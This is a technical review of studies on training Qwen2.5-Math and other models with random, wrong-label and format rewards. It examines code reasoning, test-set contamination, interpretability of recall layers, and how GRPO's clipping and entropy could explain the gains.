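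This negative result is weaker than it looks because Shao and colleagues left out the entropy bonus and used the same question for every model, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models may need different questions. The change in set-up mattered even within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 in Shao and colleagues' run, while the model that Wang and colleagues released scores 71.2. Wang and colleagues had also reported that one-example training works on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Together, these results suggest that the method doesn't transfer to other model families without tuning, and it may not transfer even with tuning.

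### Test-time training

The other method, test-time reinforcement learning by Zuo and colleagues, trains the model on the test questions without their answers and rewards responses that agree with its current majority vote. The majority-vote reward in the table above instead uses separate training questions and labels that are fixed before training begins.

Shao and colleagues ran Zuo's released code on the same ten models with its original settings, which they didn't tune for each model because of the compute required. The Qwen models improved strongly and the others didn't, again with a few exceptions.

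A majority vote only helps if the model's most common answer is usually right, or at least usually comes from sound reasoning. If that answer is usually wrong, the method trains the model to be more consistently wrong. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) have since tried to fix this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They propose a new version of the method and report that it outperforms the existing ones.

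### Code reasoning

If the reward didn't teach Qwen2.5-Math anything, the improvement had to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that the other models lacked and found that Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python.

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes down the distance formula, a short Python program that computes it, and the program's output, 10.816653826391969. It then simplifies the square root and gives the correct answer, 3√13. The model has no access to a Python interpreter, so it generates the output as text, like the rest of its response, and gets every digit right. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning.

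The predicted output isn't always right. When asked to write 999 in base six, the model produces a sensible program and then predicts that it prints 4323. The correct answer is 4343.

They counted a response as code reasoning if it contained the word "python". Here is how often that happened on MATH-500 before any training, and how accurate the responses were:

| Model | Responses with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
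|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

The first version of the paper reports two accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses without code, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in the table. The 28.0% must be right. The model wrote 325 responses with code, of which 60.9% were correct, and 175 without. An accuracy of 28.0% without code gives 247 correct responses in total, which matches the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%, while 35.0% would give 259. The share of responses without code is also 35.0%, so that number was probably put in the wrong cell.

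Responses with code were correct more often than those without it in the Qwen2.5-Math models, but less often in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT. The figures for the last two are less reliable than they look, because Qwen2.5-7B produced only 39 responses without code and OLMo2-7B-SFT only ten. The other models Shao and colleagues list, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and the Llama models, never produced code.

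Under most of the rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to around 90% within 15 training steps. Under the coin-toss reward, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. This fits the idea that training strengthened a habit the model already had, which happened to be a good one.

### Where the gain came from

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions by whether the model used code before training and whether it did at step 150, then calculated each group's share of the net gain in correct answers. On average over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions that the model first answered in plain language and later with code.

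That average hides a wide range. The counts they print for each reward allow the same calculation one reward at a time:

| Reward | Score at step 150 | Responses with code at step 150 (%) | Gain from questions that switched to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 47.4 | 36 of 144 (25%) |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 72.4 | 68 of 135 (50%) |
| Wrong label | 73.6 | 86.0 | 71 of 121 (59%) |
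| Format | 71.4 | 93.2 | 83 of 110 (75%) |
| Coin toss | 65.0 | 82.0 | 64 of 78 (82%) |

Switching to code accounted for a larger share of the gain when the reward was less accurate. It accounted for nearly all of the gain when a coin toss decided the reward, but only a quarter when the reward was based on correct answers. In the latter case, the largest part of the gain (62 of 144) came from 103 questions that the model answered in plain language both before and after training. It solved 29 of them at the start and 91 at step 150.

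Under correct rewards, code use rose sharply early on, as in the other runs, but then declined while accuracy in plain language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from correct answers. This is the best evidence in their experiments that the correct reward does more than noise, better than the 7.7-point gap, because it shows a difference in how the model solves problems as well as in how many it solves.

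The questions are grouped partly by how the trained model answered them, and it may use plain language for the easy questions. In the coin-toss run, accuracy on the 33 questions answered in plain language both before and after training rose from 45.5% to 93.9%, which is hard to attribute to random rewards. So the table shows which questions improved, but not that writing code caused the improvement.

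Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, initially wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, and 93.9% of its gain came from questions where it stopped using code. Even the wrong-label reward reduced its code use. So spurious rewards don't always strengthen a model's most common habit, at least when they carry some information about the answer, as a wrong label does.

### Forcing and forbidding code

To test whether code really causes the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the models use it. They forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." and did no training at all:

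| Model | MATH-500 normally | With the forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 18.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, a larger gain than 300 steps of training with the format reward produced. The same sentence lowered the scores of most models that don't reason well in code, as the theory predicts.

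But the sentence has effects besides making models write code. Qwen2.5-7B was already writing code in 92.2% of its responses, with 39.9% accuracy, so forcing it to write code in the rest should have left its score near 40, but the score fell to 22.2. Perhaps the sentence makes the model start programming before it has thought about the problem. Some of the change in the other rows may also come from the sentence and not from the code.

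Next they trained the models to use code by giving a reward of 1 to any response that contained "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its responses. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

They also tried the reverse, and combined three of the original rewards with a ban. A response had to satisfy the original rule and also avoid the word "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

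- With the format reward, the gain disappeared.
- With the wrong-label reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, though it shrank on AMC and AIME.
- With the correct answer, the model still gained.

The format result supports the code explanation, but the wrong-label result is a problem for it. If the gain came mainly from code, banning code should have greatly lowered the wrong-label run's score on MATH-500, but the score did not fall. Shao and colleagues accept that training on wrong labels must also bring out other useful habits.

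Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo2 models do, and responses with code often avoid this. Training with a reward of 1 for any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little or nothing for the others. So code may help partly because the model writes a program, states a result and stops. About a fifth of the untrained model's responses had no readable answer under this prompt, so its score could rise a lot without any improvement in its mathematics.

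The ban on code helped models that reason badly in code. OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy when trained with the format reward or the wrong-label reward alone, but with the ban added it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. Shao and colleagues chose the ban to address a weakness they already knew about, so these gains don't show that the format or wrong-label reward itself works on OLMo2.

Code reasoning is best understood as one example of a habit that training can bring out. Shao and colleagues also call it a case study, not a complete explanation.

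### What changed in the 2026 revision

The June 2025 abstract gave a tentative explanation, that RLVR "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining", and left the exact mechanism for future work. The body of the paper already included the conjecture that the clip in GRPO was responsible.

In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues moved the clip into the abstract as their explanation. They now write that it creates a bias that can strengthen behaviour the model already favours, even when the reward is uninformative. They present code reasoning as a case study of such behaviour. The abstract no longer reports the gains from the format, wrong-label and majority-vote rewards.

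The revision also gives firmer advice. The first version said that future research should "possibly" check its results on diverse models, and the revision stresses the importance of doing so. In the ICML lay summary, Shao and colleagues go further and recommend that future work include spurious-reward runs as diagnostic controls.

### How to run the control

The control needs the same model, questions, prompt, algorithm, settings and test as the run it checks. The algorithm is especially important because it may itself produce the gain seen with random rewards, so a random-reward run with GRPO is not a valid control for a method that uses a different update rule.

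Training with a random reward tests whether the reward matters at all. Training with a format reward tests more narrowly whether rewarding correct answers has any effect beyond that of rewarding correctly formatted ones. A paper about a new reward should probably include both controls, since which one performed better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed between steps 150 and 300.

The control also has to run as long as the main experiment. Someone who stopped the coin-toss run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 50 would have concluded that random rewards have no effect. Several seeds are better than one, particularly if the researchers have changed the clipping, since Shao and colleagues found that random-reward runs without clipping varied greatly from seed to seed.

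Training on questions the model is unlikely to have seen helps rule out the possibility that the run only helps it recall what it has memorized. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose training data that doesn't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, and they still report that spurious rewards can bring gains.

Adding a control run with random or wrong rewards roughly doubles the compute an experiment needs, and adding both roughly triples it. A run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

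### How to read the result

The gap between the main run and the control is the number to look at, rather than the share of the gain that the control reproduces, because the share depends on the starting score. From the published baseline of 49.4, the coin toss reproduces 74% of the gain from correct answers. From the 69.0 that Liu and colleagues measured without a template, it reproduces 1.8 points out of 9.5, or 19%. The same two trained models could be described as showing that noise gives three quarters of the gain or that correct answers give four fifths of it, although the gap between them is 7.7 points in both cases.

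Subtracting the control from the main run also doesn't divide the gain into 21.4 points unrelated to correct answers and 7.7 points due to them. The two runs improved on different questions by different means, so the gain from training on correct answers didn't necessarily include the improvement that noise produces.

Suppose a group invents a reward that needs no labelled answers, uses it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same set-up as Shao and colleagues, and reports a gain of 20 points on MATH-500. This might look like a success, but random rewards produced a slightly larger gain in that set-up. If the group then gets 10 points on OLMo2-7B, where random rewards gave no gain, the second result is far better evidence for the reward, even though it's half the size.

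## Checking whether the model has memorised the test questions

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and rewards for matching wrong labels raised it by more. One possible explanation is contamination. If the test questions, or close copies, were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning might only be making the model better at recalling answers it had seen. Alibaba hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't search it. Wu and colleagues instead looked for signs in the model's output that it had seen the questions before.

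### Completing a truncated question

Each test question was cut off after the first 60% of its text, and the model was given that fragment with no template and continued it with greedy decoding. A model that has seen the question often enough may write the original ending word for word, while one that has never seen it should make up a plausible ending. The main measure is the share of questions completed exactly. The test was repeated with 40% and 80% of each question.

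One MATH-500 question asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original question and solved it correctly (the answer is 7), although nothing in those words points to 2²⁴. Given the same words, Llama-3.1-8B made up a question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and picked one.

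These are the shares of questions that each base model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rebuilt 273 of the 500 MATH questions and Llama rebuilt 19. With only 40% of the text, the counts were 196 and 3.

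The last two tests contain problems published after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and there the model's exact completions disappear, so Qwen probably isn't just good at guessing how mathematics problems end. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025, so some endings are predictable and the 80% results overstate exposure. Minerva Math shows that an old public test isn't necessarily contaminated.

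Moving to a newer Qwen model doesn't solve the problem. Given fragments of the questions, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 and a third of AIME 2024, and the smaller Qwen3 base models completed less. Their chat versions completed only 5 to 7% of MATH-500, probably because chat models tend to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it. A low figure for a chat model is therefore weak evidence about its base model.

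### Alibaba's filter

The completion rates cast doubt on the filtering by Yang and colleagues, who searched for shared thirteen-word runs to keep MATH out of the pretraining data. They also required the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order) to exceed a ratio of 0.6. They say this second condition reduces missed cases, but as they describe it, it would let more text through, because they remove a document only if it meets both conditions. They don't say what they divide the subsequence's length by to get the ratio. If it was the length of the whole document, a single test problem on a long page of exercises would stay in the data.

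The Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report names only GSM8K and MATH as examples of the tests it filtered against in the pretraining data. Its list for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data is much longer and includes AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Qwen2.5-Math may have inherited some exposure to test questions from the general Qwen2.5 models. But the general 7B model completes 21.2% of MATH-500 questions and the mathematics model completes 54.6%, so most of the recall seems to come from the additional mathematics pretraining.

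Near-copies of test questions are also a concern. Yang and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the MATH training questions closely resemble questions in the test sets, and say they removed those as well. In one pair, Krista puts 1 cent in her bank on a Sunday and doubles her deposit each day. The training question asks on which day of the week the total first exceeds $2 (Sunday), and the test question asks the same about $5 (Monday).

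When a test question closely resembles a training question but has a different answer, a model that recalls the training answer gets it wrong, while a model that recalls the method gets it right. Researchers can create such questions by changing the numbers in a test question and recomputing the answer. A model that still succeeds can't be reciting a stored answer, though it may be following a stored solution. Rewriting the story around the same calculation tests whether the model recognises the problem without its familiar wording. Neither change makes a question entirely new, and both can alter its difficulty, so a fair comparison needs another model's scores on the same altered questions.

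### Answers to questions the model hasn't fully read

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer to the original question. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template, averaged over 16 samples:

| Test | Whole question | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5 | 57.3 | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
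| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The most striking row is AIME 2024, where the model keeps more than three quarters of its score when 60% of each question is missing, while its AIME 2025 score falls to zero. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare.

Guessing matters more on MATH-500 because many answers are small numbers. Given only the first 60% of each question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 14.2% correctly, with the same sampling and no template. This is a better comparison than the Llama base model, which Wu and colleagues often quote. The base model scores only 3.1% on whole questions in this set-up, so its score can barely fall when the questions are cut short.

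The prompt affects this test as much as it affects ordinary scores. With Alibaba's chat template and greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answers 20.2% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 53.6% without the template. A chat template can therefore hide memorised answers as well as mathematical ability.

### Exposure and recall

Word-for-word completion is strong evidence that the model saw the question's text in training, probably many times. It doesn't show that the model recalls the answer, because the model may also be able to solve the question. In the 2²⁴ example, the model reconstructed the question and then wrote out a derivation, which is valid whether or not the model had seen it before.

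A model's ability to complete test questions is even weaker evidence about where a gain from training comes from. The exposure happened before reinforcement learning began, so it inflates the starting score as well as the final one. Contamination can explain the gain only if training makes recall more frequent or more successful.

Wu and colleagues infer that the gains from random rewards come from recall, based on the fact that training returns the model to its template-free score. But recall and problem-solving both work better without the template, so recovering either would produce the same curve. A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into the 273 questions the model can complete from a partial prompt and the 227 it can't, then compare the gains on each group. If the gains come from recall, most of them should be in the first group. The comparison would need to control for difficulty,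 since the questions that appear most often on the web may also be easier.

They compared the wording of responses before and after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones. On new arithmetic problems it was between 0.19 and 0.28. They read the higher overlap as retrieval of memorised solutions, but it could equally mean that the model already had a settled way of solving these problems and training didn't change it. A word problem and a string of decimals also produce very different text, so some of the difference between the two tests is unrelated to memory.

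### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 make a more natural comparison, since only the 2024 problems were public when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards added about 10 points on AIME 2024 but changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

This is what one would expect if spurious rewards mostly helped the model recall answers. However, 4.5 points on a thirty-problem test is little more than one problem, and the standard error on a single AIME score is about 6.5 points for a model that solves about 15% of the problems. Three different rewards gave nearly the same result on AIME 2024, which gives the contrast some support, but those runs share a starting model and the same thirty questions.

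The untrained model also scores much lower on the full AIME 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones (6.9% against 18.3%). That could be because the 2025 exam was harder for it or because the 2024 questions were in its training data. Better output formatting or a switch to code helps only on problems the model can nearly solve, so training with spurious rewards would raise scores less on a harder exam even without any memorisation.

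### New arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of exposure by generating their own questions. Their program, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins these at random using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. The model can't have memorised the questions because they didn't exist. One five-step example is

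$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

Almost no response would match a number like this exactly, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely give a signal. They used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1-0.5\cdot\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\cdot\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998, although it leaves out the whole middle term. An answer of 8600 still gets 0.499 because the relative error is tiny. So a high reward doesn't always mean that the model carried out every step.

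They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, separately for five-step and ten-step expressions:

- With the correct reward, performance rose steadily. It passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which is the highest reward among 16 attempts at each problem.
- With random rewards or wrong labels, training was unstable. The small gains at five steps, which they attribute to learning the answer format, faded at ten.
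- With the inverted reward, which pays for being wrong, performance collapsed quickly.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with the correct reward. With spurious rewards it fell below its untrained greedy score.

The experiment shows that the correct reward does something on these problems that random rewards can't. Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. The other explanation they considered was a base model that is strong at mathematics, but they argued that such a model should also gain from spurious rewards on clean problems, and this one didn't.

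That argument omits a third possibility, that spurious training strengthens habits that help with competition problems, such as stopping after a boxed answer, but do little for ten steps of decimal arithmetic. RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also tests a different skill. It requires long, precise calculation, while a competition problem mostly requires choosing the right approach. To isolate contamination, the new problems would have to resemble MATH-500 in everything except their publication date.

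LiveMathBench comes closer to that, and its results don't fit an explanation based on recall alone. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy there improved slightly after training with spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. The paper attributes this to better formatting and latent ability, although it argues that memorisation explains the gains on MATH-500.

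### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan and colleagues tried to find the part of the network that retrieves memorised answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They focused on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they call "leaked", and used questions it got right both times as a "stable" comparison group.

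They first measured perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\Big)$$

where $P(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. During wrong-label training, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. So the model found the answers more predictable even as it got worse at predicting the text overall. In Llama and OLMo2 models, both rose. Yan and colleagues take the split as a sign of memorised answers, although a model that had become better at solving the problems would also find the correct answers more predictable.

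They then looked at the model's 28 layers, which process the text one after another. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block that works on each token separately and that many researchers think stores facts. Four methods pointed to roughly the same place:

- They copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked how much of the accuracy gain came with them. The MLPs carried more than the attention blocks. The recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.
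- They replaced parts of each MLP with uninformative values and measured how much the output changed. For two of the three parts, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22.
- They translated the intermediate states into words. In one question with the answer 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then pushed strongly towards "4".
- They modelled how the internal states of leaked and stable questions change from layer to layer. The two groups separated most strongly at layers 18 to 20.

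From this they propose that layers 18 to 20 (the "anchor") trigger retrieval and that layers 21 and 22 (the "adapter") adjust the later processing to fit. The first result doesn't single out layers 18 to 20 as clearly as it seems to, because recovery was already high in earlier layers. Layers 18 to 20 stand out mainly because they are the last ones before recovery drops.

### Interventions on those layers

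Finding a difference doesn't show that it causes recall, so Yan and colleagues changed the layers and measured accuracy on the leaked questions:

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, with the MLPs of layers 18–20 reset to base | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with the MLPs of layers 21–22 reset to base | 92 | 78 |
| Base, with only the trained layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
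| Base | 78 | 50 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removes 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math, and barely affects results on the stable questions. But the trained layers can't reproduce the gain alone. Putting both groups of trained layers into the base model gave a score of 46 on Minerva Math, which is below the base model's score.

The bottom row is a more serious problem. By definition, the base model got every leaked question wrong, yet it scores 78 on the MATH-500 ones here. The two tests probably differed in prompt or sampling. Yan and colleagues attribute the 78 to contamination that existed before training. The score also means that the base model can often answer most of the "leaked" questions, which would be true of ordinary borderline questions too. Changing any of the model's layers should disrupt its answers to borderline questions more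 easily than its answers to stable ones.

Another reason to doubt that Minerva Math is an example of leakage is that the base model rebuilt only one of its 272 questions in the 60% test. Yan and colleagues chose it because its scores changed so much under spurious training, and they report that the trained model completed more of its truncated questions. But a large gain on a test with so little sign of prior exposure is, if anything, evidence that spurious rewards can help without recall.

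They also scaled the activity of individual neurons up or down. At layer 18, suppressing ten neurons lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and amplifying them raised it by 4.4, but there was no consistent pattern on LiveMathBench. However, the selection formula favours neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so amplifying them could raise accuracy whether the model had memorised the answer or worked it out. Accuracies in the full grid of results differ in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per setting and an effect of only one or two questions.

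The last intervention is more useful as an audit. A small classifier uses the model's state at layer 19 to estimate how likely a question is to belong to the leaked group. When the estimate exceeds a threshold that only about 1% of control prompts exceed, the program halves the activity of 50 neurons.

The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that went from wrong to right, and none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems. When Yan and colleagues suppressed neurons in their proposed memorisation mechanism, 19 of the 128 correct answers (about 15%) disappeared. Some of the remaining 109 may still come from memory, because the intervention is partial and they say the shortcut is spread across layers. But the audit directly ties only a minority of the gain to that mechanism.

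The mechanism also holds only partly in Qwen3-8B. Like Qwen2.5-Math, that model completes truncated questions, and its MLPs show a similar peak, though at layer 33. But copying activations between its trained and untrained versions gave no middle-layer pattern, and the results looked more like those for Llama and OLMo2.

It is well established that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included MATH-500 questions. But if Chen and colleagues are right that Llama and QwQ models also score higher after training with random rewards, recall can't be the only way a spurious reward raises a score.

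## Explaining why a random reward can raise accuracy

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin toss raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, even though such rewards carry no information about which responses are right. Researchers disagree about the cause. Their proposed explanations include the clipping in GRPO's formula, memorised test questions, how often the model is already right, and what it learned shortly before reinforcement learning began.

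### The average update under a coin toss

If a group of four responses receives the random rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite draw, 0, 1, 0, 1, is equally likely and reverses every sign. Every possible draw has such an opposite, so each response's advantage averages zero, whatever the response contains. Before the model has changed, every probability ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, so the updates from opposite draws cancel.

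Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They also show that the model still drifts at random, because a training run gets one sequence of tosses, not the average over all possible sequences. The prompt and the model's own responses determine which directions it can drift in, because each update only makes those responses more or less likely.

Even the average behaviour can change, because probabilities don't change linearly with the weights. Suppose a model uses a helpful method in 12% of its responses, and an update moves the log-odds of using it up or down by 1 with equal chance. The share becomes either 27% or 5%, which average 16%. If the share starts at 88%, the same update gives 95% or 73%, which average 84%.

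So random drift can help or harm. This simple version doesn't explain why code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65% of responses to 95.6% under the coin-toss reward. Starting from 65%, the calculation gives an average of 62%.

### What the clip adds

The clip breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. Suppose a token with probability ratio $\rho$ has an advantage of $+a$ or $-a$ with equal chance. GRPO takes the smaller of the unclipped and clipped terms:

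$$\begin{aligned}
\text{advantage } +a:&\quad a\,\min(\rho,\ \text{clip}(\rho))\\
\text{advantage } -a:&\quad -a\,\max(\rho,\ \text{clip}(\rho))
\end{aligned}$$

The average of the two is

$$\mathbb{E}[J]=-\frac{a}{2}\,\big|\rho-\text{clip}(\rho)\big|$$

With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 and $\rho = 1.5$, heads contributes $1.2a$ to the objective and tails contributes $-1.5a$, so the average is $-0.15a$. With $\rho = 1.1$, the two contributions cancel. The expected objective is therefore zero inside the range and falls below zero outside it, in proportion to the distance from the nearest edge.

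Because training maximises the objective, the clip on average pushes a token's probability back towards the allowed range when that probability has changed a lot since the model wrote the response.

Shao and colleagues argue that this bias amplifies habits the model already has. As Chen and colleagues restate the argument, the clip's upper bound limits a token's increase to 20% of its old probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Common tokens can therefore gain more in absolute terms, and habits made of them can become more frequent.

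The argument is incomplete in this form. The lower edge of the clip also allows common tokens to lose more probability, and under a random reward losses are as likely as gains. Common tokens may still gain on balance because the upper edge limits only less likely tokens. A token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the results of random-reward runs varied greatly between seeds, and Mao and colleagues point out that some of those runs still reached high scores. This is consistent with the clip making gains more dependable, but not with it being necessary for them.

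### Measuring the clip's effect

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried to measure how much the clip contributes. They split the objective for a response into its unclipped value and the correction from the clip's upper edge, then bounded the size of each. With their settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unclipped part is at least 17 times as large as the correction. The clip affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They conclude that the clip provides no meaningful learning signal.

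The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under a coin toss, the unclipped part is as likely to be positive as negative, so it largely cancels over many responses, while the penalty derived above always has the same sign. The sum of $n$ random terms of size 17 grows like $17\sqrt{n}$, while $n$ terms of size 1 with the same sign add up to $n$. The two are equal at 17² = 289 responses, and a single training step in the original experiment used 1,024. The factor of 17 therefore can't rule out that the clip matters, but this doesn't show that it does, because the actual correction may be far smaller than the bound allows.

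Their training runs are more persuasive. They used the same training questions, learning rate and group size as Shao and colleagues, but their prompt asked for a boxed answer. They repeated the random-reward run several times with and without the clip. Accuracy sometimes fell with the clip and often rose without it. They also tried tighter clips of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. At every setting, some runs failed, and the successful ones ended at roughly 70% on MATH-500 regardless of how tight the clip was.

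That ceiling is close to the 69.0 that the untrained model scores with no template. Clip strength doesn't change the final accuracy of a successful run.

Chen and colleagues also discuss a blog post by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and could make it worse. Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate five times smaller, half the batch size, different training questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared directly, but they show that the gain depends on the settings.

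### Confidence and entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses, so it is low when the model nearly always writes the same thing. Several groups had trained models directly to lower their entropy, without checking any answers, and reported better reasoning. This suggested that random rewards might work by making the model more confident.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy, which fell steadily in their clipped runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rose in their unclipped runs. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the gain doesn't require a fall in entropy.

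They also worked out when random, unclipped updates should raise entropy. For a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and rises if the probability is above that. They estimated the equivalent quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, using 64 responses to each. On 358 of the questions, the model's probabilities were lopsided enough for entropy to rise, which matches the unclipped runs.

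A fall in entropy isn't enough to raise accuracy either. Training the same model on past AIME problems, which are much harder for it, lowered its entropy, but its MATH-500 accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. Lower entropy makes the model's most likely responses even more likely. This raises accuracy if those responses are usually right, but on hard problems they are often wrong.

Wang and colleagues got a 27.4-point gain from an entropy bonus alone. This also counts against the simple account, because the bonus pushes entropy up.

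### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how often the model is already right. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. With correct rewards, the group's average reward is 0.75, so each correct response is 0.25 above it and the twelve together get +3. With coin-toss rewards, some wrong responses earn a 1 and some correct ones earn a 0, so the correct responses together get less. They call the shortfall the damage, $\Delta$. For $n_c$ correct responses in a group of $G$:

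$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

| Correct responses out of 16 | Average damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

When accuracy is above half, a more accurate model is damaged less, and the damage varies less. They also prove that, as accuracy rises further, a smaller share of the damage comes from draws in which the wrongly rewarded responses outnumber the correct ones left unrewarded. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to gain from random rewards. This fits their observation that training curves are smoother for models that start near 70% accuracy than for those that start near 50%.

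The formula can account for smoother curves, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. The average damage is exactly the total that correct rewards would have given the correct responses, +3 in the example, so a coin toss removes the whole signal on average. This is true for both strong and weak models, and a strong model loses less only because it started with less signal. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that gets 4 of 16 right has the same average damage as one that gets 12 right.

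### Gains on Llama and QwQ models

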